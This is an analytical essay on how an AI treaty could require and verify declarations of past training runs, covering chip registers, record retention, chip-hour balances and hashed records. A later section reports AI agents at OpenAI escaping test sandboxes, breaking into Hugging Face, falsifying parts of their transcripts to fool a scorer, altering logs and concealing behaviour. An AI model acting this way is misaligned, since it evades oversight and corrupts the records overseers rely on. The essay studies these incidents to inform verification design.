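- encrypt the data and keep it in the owner's own country
- store only a small random sample, chosen in a way that inspectors can verify.

The third option protects privacy but would leave almost no history. If a whistleblower came forward two years later, inspectors might find that the relevant prompts had been lawfully deleted within a week. A random sample would be more useful to them, because even a thin record covering several years can contradict a false account. Baker and colleagues mainly want to verify how chips are used while an agreement is operating, so short storage suits them. They do not propose a declaration of earlier training.

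Cost is a weak argument for deleting data early. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model on it. Their calculation assumes that a 2-terabyte drive costs $90, that the data stays on it for a month and that the drive lasts a year:

90 ÷ (2 × 10¹² bytes × 12 months) ≈ $3.8 × 10⁻¹² per byte

Processing a byte of text costs about $2.0 × 10⁻⁸, assuming a model with 70 billion weights and an Nvidia H100 chip rented at $2 an hour. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 0.02 percent, close enough to their rounded figure.

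Storing the same data for five years would cost 60 times as much, or a little over 1 percent of the cost of processing it. It would cost less if the drives last longer than a year. Storage is a larger share of the processing cost for smaller models because they are cheaper to run. The estimate leaves out the cost of guarding the data, which may well exceed the cost of storing it for medical or military material.

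At the same storage price, snapshots of a model would be cheap too. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or about $6 worth of disk. A snapshot every day for three months would cost less than $600. The full state needed to resume training is several times larger, but storing it would still cost little compared with the training itself.

### A draft agreement with thresholds and a chip register

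The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. States would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and supply the code, the training data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run.

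States also have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, including locations and serial numbers where available. They must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. To guard against unilateral destruction, which caused much trouble in Iraq, the draft counts a broken chip as working until the new international body certifies that it was destroyed under supervision.

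The article on training is weaker on preserving evidence. It lets the international body ask for copies of a model during training, but forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. It sets no period for which the developer must keep the data after the run, so if a dispute arose three years later, there might be nothing left to examine.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have its inspection agency keep training reports to itself unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would share them with the United States and China. Sharing exposes more secrets, but it also gives the record to a rival government with a strong interest in keeping it.

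Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding chips shows how a treaty can partly avoid the need for historical records. They calculate how long a group of H100s running at full speed would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and propose finding the larger groups first.

| H100s in the group | Time to reach the limit | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
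| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors should reach all but the largest groups of chips before anyone could use them to finish a banned training run that began when the agreement took effect. (Under the timetable, finding the smallest groups is expected to take two years, even though the draft makes their registration due after 120 days.) But a state could finish an enormous run the week before the agreement took effect, and nothing in the article on training would require it to report the resulting model.

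### Why the proposals leave out earlier training

None of these proposals asks states for a full historical declaration. Scher and colleagues come closest by seeking chip sales records from "the previous few years". Records from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server builders, would show who bought chips, and governments would compare those sales with the declared groups. International inspectors might see only samples of the records. UNSCOM similarly used foreign sales figures to expose Iraq's biological programme.

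These records would help show whether a chip register was complete, but not what anyone had trained. They would also miss chips that changed hands illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the sellers' records would list those chips as being elsewhere. Their plan for the years before a full agreement also includes voluntary disclosure of how many models above a certain size each country has. These counts would cover some past work, but not the methods behind it.

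The proposals give mostly practical reasons for concentrating on the future. Shavit writes that older chips lack the necessary recording features. Scher and colleagues note that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their draft's limit by mid-2025, and that developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, so the draft allows their continued use but limits further training on them to 10²³ FLOP. Secrecy is another likely reason, since Baker expects chip users to resist anything that might expose their data or software.

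The argument about released models is convincing because anyone can download them and check what they do, but it does not apply to models that a government or company has kept secret. A state caught with an unfamiliar model could say that it had trained the model before the agreement took effect, just as a nuclear-armed state could claim that undeclared plutonium predated a production ban. Physicists can date plutonium from its decay, but a model's weights do not decay. A model's knowledge of recent events can show that training continued after a certain date, though a developer could hide this by leaving recent material out of the training data.

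If MIRI's agreement succeeded in its aim of stopping AI's rapid advance, the most capable model trained in secret beforehand could keep its lead for years, and the state that held it would have had no duty to declare it. While AI is still advancing quickly, a hidden model might not matter much, because newer models would soon overtake it.

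## How an AI agreement could require and check a history of training

To remove that advantage, an AI agreement would have to make each state declare the large training runs conducted on its territory before it joined, and the models that remain from them. Weapons treaties offer precedents for most of the wording, and recent research on AI verification indicates roughly how much of the declaration inspectors could check.

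### Choosing a cut-off date and a size threshold

A cut-off date of 1 January 2023 would be defensible for declaring past training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, has weaker data for earlier years, so inspectors would have little to compare an older declaration with. But the cut-off should not exempt older models that still exist. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise need not declare production before 1946, but must declare older weapons still on their territory.

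A size threshold keeps the list of runs manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban new training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The threshold for past runs should be well below the limit on new ones, because a developer can build one powerful model from several smaller runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not count plants that can make less than 1 tonne a year, which may have let Russia say very little about its work on Novichok agents.

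The agreement also has to specify which computing counts towards the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the computing a developer uses to produce the finished system, including abandoned branches of development and any "teacher" model whose outputs served as training data. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of a stronger model that helped to train it. Under a narrower rule, a state could truthfully declare a small final training run and omit the large earlier run it depended on.

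Casper and colleagues would exempt models that other people released for free, since anyone can use those. They suggest regulators might still count a model the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model to keep most of the work out of the total.

### What states would declare

The declaration would need three lists:

- AI chips acquired since the cut-off date, with the type, number, seller and delivery date, and what became of any that the owner resold or scrapped. UNSCOM could account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles because it had the supplier's delivery data.
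- Training runs above the threshold, including failed ones, with the dates, place, chips, number of operations, sources of data and resulting models. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers factories that no longer exist.
- Surviving models above the threshold and everyone who holds a copy, including foreign governments. The INF Treaty had no such rule for transfers, and 72 SS-23 missiles went undeclared.

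The third list could also address an otherwise common excuse, that an unfamiliar model predates the agreement. Each state would submit a hash of every surviving model by a deadline, without revealing the weights. After that, inspectors would treat any large model that matched no hash as new. A state could not submit extra hashes to cover future models, because it could not feasibly create a model to match one of them.

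This presumption would be hard on a company that had forgotten about a model in its archive, so the agreement would need a procedure for late filing. Developers would also have to keep the exact file they had hashed, not just a compressed copy.

### Freezing and keeping the original records

The duty to preserve records should start on the day of signature, because waiting for ratification would give parties months to destroy them. It should also name the documents it covers, which the Security Council failed to do when it told Iraq to stop destroying "material or equipment". For AI, the list would include training logs, job schedules, snapshots of models, code, inventories of training data, delivery notes for chips, cloud invoices and electricity readings. The duty would also require switching off any software that deletes old logs on a schedule.

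Well-meant repairs can destroy evidence too. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that AI agents had overloaded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also cleared a message board that the agents had improvised there, which the leaders responding to the problem did not yet know existed. The company could still review earlier activity through the agents' transcripts. A freeze should therefore cover overlapping records, even where they look redundant.

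The IAEA's five-year minimum for keeping records would be too short, as its investigators found when they needed South African logs from the 1970s. It would be better to keep records for as long as anyone in the state holds the model or another model built from it, and for several years after that. Baker and colleagues add that long storage would let inspectors re-examine saved programs once their methods improve, which might deter a state that can fool today's tests. Users' prompts are far more sensitive, so a small random sample of them would have to be enough.

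### Honest gaps and corrections

Some training records will already be gone, so the agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for old transfers, under which a state declares what it still knows and explains why it cannot supply the rest. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates if the developer shows its calculation, and suggest that regulators publish acceptable margins of error.

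The treatment of a correction should depend on when it is made. A state could be allowed to amend its declaration without penalty for the first year, for example, with each change dated and filed beside the original. Even a large correction can be innocent, since the American government was once wrong about its own uranium by 51 tonnes. An amendment deserves less trust if it comes only after inspectors have found the omission, because Iraq amended its accounts this way for years.

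If the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then focus on the doubtful site or activity, then seek more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Switching off chips would stop a banned run in progress but would do little about one that ended two years earlier, so resolving a dispute about past training would depend more on access to people and files.

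### A balance of chip-hours

Suppose a developer had 100,000 AI chips for a whole year and submits this account of them:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 876 |
| Declared training | 400 |
| Serving users | 350 |
| Idle | 100 |
| Unexplained | 26 |

The unexplained entry is 3 percent of the total. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40 percent of that rate, the missing hours could have supplied:

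26,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The gap is large enough for a run more than three times that size. But crashed jobs, maintenance and poor bookkeeping could easily account for 3 percent of a year, so the gap does not show that such a run took place.

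How accurate the account must be depends on the size of run that inspectors want to rule out:

| Size of run (operations) | Chip-hours needed (millions) | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.7 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 69 | 8% |
| 10²⁷ | 694 | 79% |

A 3 percent gap in the accounts would be small enough for an agreement that covered only training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the gap would have to be nearly 40 times smaller.

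The declared entries also have errors, and training is hard to measure. Inspectors can work out how many operations a declared run needed, but they have to assume a utilisation rate to convert these into chip-hours. Baker and colleagues advise assuming a high rate, so that a developer cannot gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than it admits. They report that training commonly reaches about 50 percent utilisation. If inspectors assumed that rate, they would credit the developer with 320 million chip-hours of training instead of 400 million, and the gap would grow from 26 million to 106 million even though the developer had told the truth.

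Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers to reach the assumed efficiency. That could work for a system that monitors current training, but it can't change how efficiently past training ran. To check a declaration of past training, inspectors would need measurements made at the time, such as the speed that the training software recorded.

A dishonest developer could also inflate its declared work to cover a hidden run, much as a state can overstate how much plutonium went to waste. It might report the same job twice or add useless calculations to the code it submits. Inspectors could look for duplicates and repeat a sample of the work. Repeating 0.1 percent of the declared training would take 1,000 similar chips about 17 days. But random samples would probably miss a forgery made by joining pieces of different runs, because it would contain few joins. To catch this, Baker and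 colleagues recommend checking every segment with a test that takes less computation.

### Outside records that could narrow the gap

Inspectors can check the first line of the account against chip sales. If the developer had 103,000 chips, the extra 3,000 would provide another 26 million chip-hours, as much as the entire gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who has the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company, and they expect that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. Inspectors with access to invoices and serial numbers should do better, except where smugglers have moved the chips.

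Those missing chips could be spread across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large training run, which is one reason they would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. At the rates in the example, even one such group could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

A state under inspection cannot alter old satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A group of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A state that actively hides its chips might conceal even a group of 100,000, though this would be difficult.

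Electricity bills are more useful at a known site, where they provide a check on the idle entry. At roughly 1 kilowatt per working chip, the unexplained hours would have used about 26 gigawatt-hours. Bills could show that supposedly idle chips had been busy, but not what they were doing. Power use is also an imprecise measure of operations. Baker and colleagues cite a training run at Meta whose speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example, an error of 1 percent would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations.

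Inspectors could also check a developer's declaration against its cloud bills, because most leading developers do not own the chips they use and providers normally charge by the chip-hour. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could learn a great deal from a few firms. But some of those firms also develop their own models, and any invoices for that work would be internal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers a rough outside check by estimating how five large developers divide their computing between research, training and serving users.

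Staff could explain discrepancies that these figures leave unresolved. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of people, and a hidden one would also need purchasing staff, electricians and data-centre technicians. Baker and colleagues propose that all employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who has reported something. For past work, inspectors should include former employees.

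The inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise a bad answer. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

With all this evidence, inspectors could probably establish the number of chips and their idle time fairly well. The chip-hours spent serving users would remain the hardest entry to check, as wartime use was in Iraq's account, because the figure is large and companies may have deleted most of the details. An error of 2 percent in that figure would be 7 million chip-hours, enough for another training run of 10²⁵ operations.

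### How records of AI training differ from records of weapons

A model is very easy to copy, so a list of copies can never be as reliable as START's list of numbered missiles. Even if a developer deletes a model in front of inspectors, another copy may be stored elsewhere. A declaration can establish that a model exists and who admits to having it, but not that every copy has been deleted.

Copying also makes late discovery less useful. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if inspectors find a banned training run only after the developer has copied the model, they have learned of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. This is a fair objection to relying on training history to prevent violations, but a weaker one to using it as a baseline, since other governments would still want to know what a rival already has.

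Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Training an AI model leaves little physical trace. Neutrons permanently mark the parts of a reactor, but a chip used for a year of secret training looks much like one used for a year to answer customers' questions.

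AI records have one advantage over nuclear ones. Inspectors could check them by repeating part of a training run, as Shavit proposed, whereas they cannot repeat past uranium enrichment. Baker and colleagues add that a model should have memorized its most recent training data especially well, so its behaviour may reveal whether the records give the wrong order of training. Researchers have tested these methods only to a limited extent, and the methods work only if someone has kept the files and suitable chips.

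The meaning of a computing threshold changes as developers become more efficient, because the same amount of computing produces a better model each year. A tonne of sarin, by contrast, was as dangerous in 1990 as in 1950. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that models well below current thresholds can be risky, but that lowering the thresholds would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities from more computing while they answer questions, without another training run. States should therefore declare the actual size and method of each run, not merely whether it exceeded a threshold, so that inspectors can reassess old runs when the threshold changes.

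Training logs also contain many secrets. Daley notes that even summaries may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. This risk is the best argument against requiring that logs be kept for a long time. It would be lower if the originals stayed in the country that made them and inspectors ran agreed tests that return only a short answer. Daley cites work on limiting such leaks in six narrow tasks, but that work falls far short of a system that could resist a hostile government.

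Baker and colleagues consider lists of chips much less sensitive than records of how the chips were used, so drafters could require the lists immediately and phase in access to training records.

Private companies hold most AI training records, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes. A government might sign a false declaration in good faith because a company had misled it. The agreement would need to require national laws that make companies preserve their records, including when they merge or go bankrupt.

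### When AI agents write the logs

Fifteen years of South African plant records were convincing partly because many people wrote them, each with recognisable habits. AI agents now do much of the work that training logs describe, and one system could in principle rewrite thousands of overlapping records to make them consistent.

AI agents have already falsified records of their own activity on a small scale. In July 2026, during tests of hacking skills, agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and the research group Redwood Research studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, always in minor ways.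 They were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts.

The agents also altered some activity logs they could reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account of the same inquiry, reports that the transcripts did not come from these logs and that the investigators saw no successful change to the transcripts' actual source. The inquiry covered only the week to 13 July, and OpenAI says agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that the company's full report described agents trying in some cases to conceal their behaviour.

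An honest government could therefore submit false logs without knowing it, although none of this amounts to forging a company's training history. Developers could reduce the risk by sending logs immediately to separate storage that accepts new entries but no changes, and that no AI agent can administer. Electricity meters and cloud invoices also become more valuable as evidence, provided the same agents do not manage those systems.

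Reading the records is also difficult. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data still missed a small part of the activity. Inspectors examining several years of training would have far more text to read. They would probably need AI to search it, and people to check samples and any finding that could lead to an accusation.

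### Amnesty or full disclosure

Most past training was presumably legal, but some companies may have used smuggled chips or copied data without permission. Those companies would have a reason to withhold a full account, because it would give evidence to prosecutors and competitors. Assad's government had a similar reason not to explain its chemical weapons plants. An amnesty could protect a state, its companies and their staff from punishment for anything they declare by the deadline.

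A very recent cut-off date, such as the day of signature, would go further by excusing governments from declaring past runs at all. The agreement could start sooner, and governments would reveal fewer secrets. It would also avoid an argument that might never end. The demand that Iraq give a complete account of its weapons continued for more than a decade after the weapons were gone. Daley expects opponents of any AI agreement to present each remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it, and a history with a 3 percent gap would leave many doubts.

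The case for full disclosure is that a hidden model remains useful to the state that has it and may help to train the next one. Inspectors who don't know about it will also misjudge how much that state could achieve with a small amount of new computing. A recent cut-off date also encourages states to rush to act before it takes effect, because negotiators discuss it for months beforehand. The Soviet Union used such an interval to move tens of thousands of weapons beyond the Urals.

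The leading country would lose more from full disclosure than its rivals would. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on how thoroughly they provided for verification, and START ranked first with 59 points out of 100. They attribute the high scores of such treaties to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections. If one country is clearly ahead in AI, that symmetry is missing, and the leading country's government may refuse to describe the methods that produced its lead.

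Requiring broad disclosure of past training runs, with amnesty for those declared, seems better than setting a very recent cut-off date. Inspectors would still learn about the forgiven runs, while a recent cut-off would leave earlier runs out of their baseline. The amnesty should not cover anything a state fails to declare. States should also be allowed to keep using the models they declare, perhaps with limits on further training, because an order to delete them would encourage concealment. This approach rewards states that raced ahead before signing, and those that held back would have good reason to resent it.

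### Sealing records before a crisis

Developers could start preserving evidence before an agreement exists. A company could publish a hash of its training records every day so that later changes could be detected, much as a state could do with a declaration of its warheads. This would commit the company to its account before it knew which details would matter in a later dispute or what lie would be useful.

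*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that data centres that routinely keep verifiable records could later use them to support claims about a specific incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat in its safety tests. Inspectors could also check that every publicly available model matches a reported training run. If all of them did, a large unreported run would be less likely, but the comparison would miss any model that a government kept for its own use.

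A published hash shows that a file existed by a certain date. Baker and colleagues suggest making the work depend on a value that inspectors supply at the time, to show that the file did not exist earlier. Together, the two methods could date a future run quite closely. For runs that have already finished, only the hash is available, and it cannot rule out changes made before it was published.

Sealing is also useless if the originals disappear, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. Logs alone may not be enough. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants people investigating AI misbehaviour to be able to run the models involved, examine complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. A sealed archive should therefore include the models and the software needed to run them.

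A seal cannot reveal a data centre that was never connected to the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to others. Declared runs might contain evidence of undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a developer that does banned research on secret chips and then uses the results in a larger, monitored run. Inspectors reviewing that run might notice a new method with no record of the experiments behind it. If the developer also did the final training on secret chips, inspectors would have no run to review.
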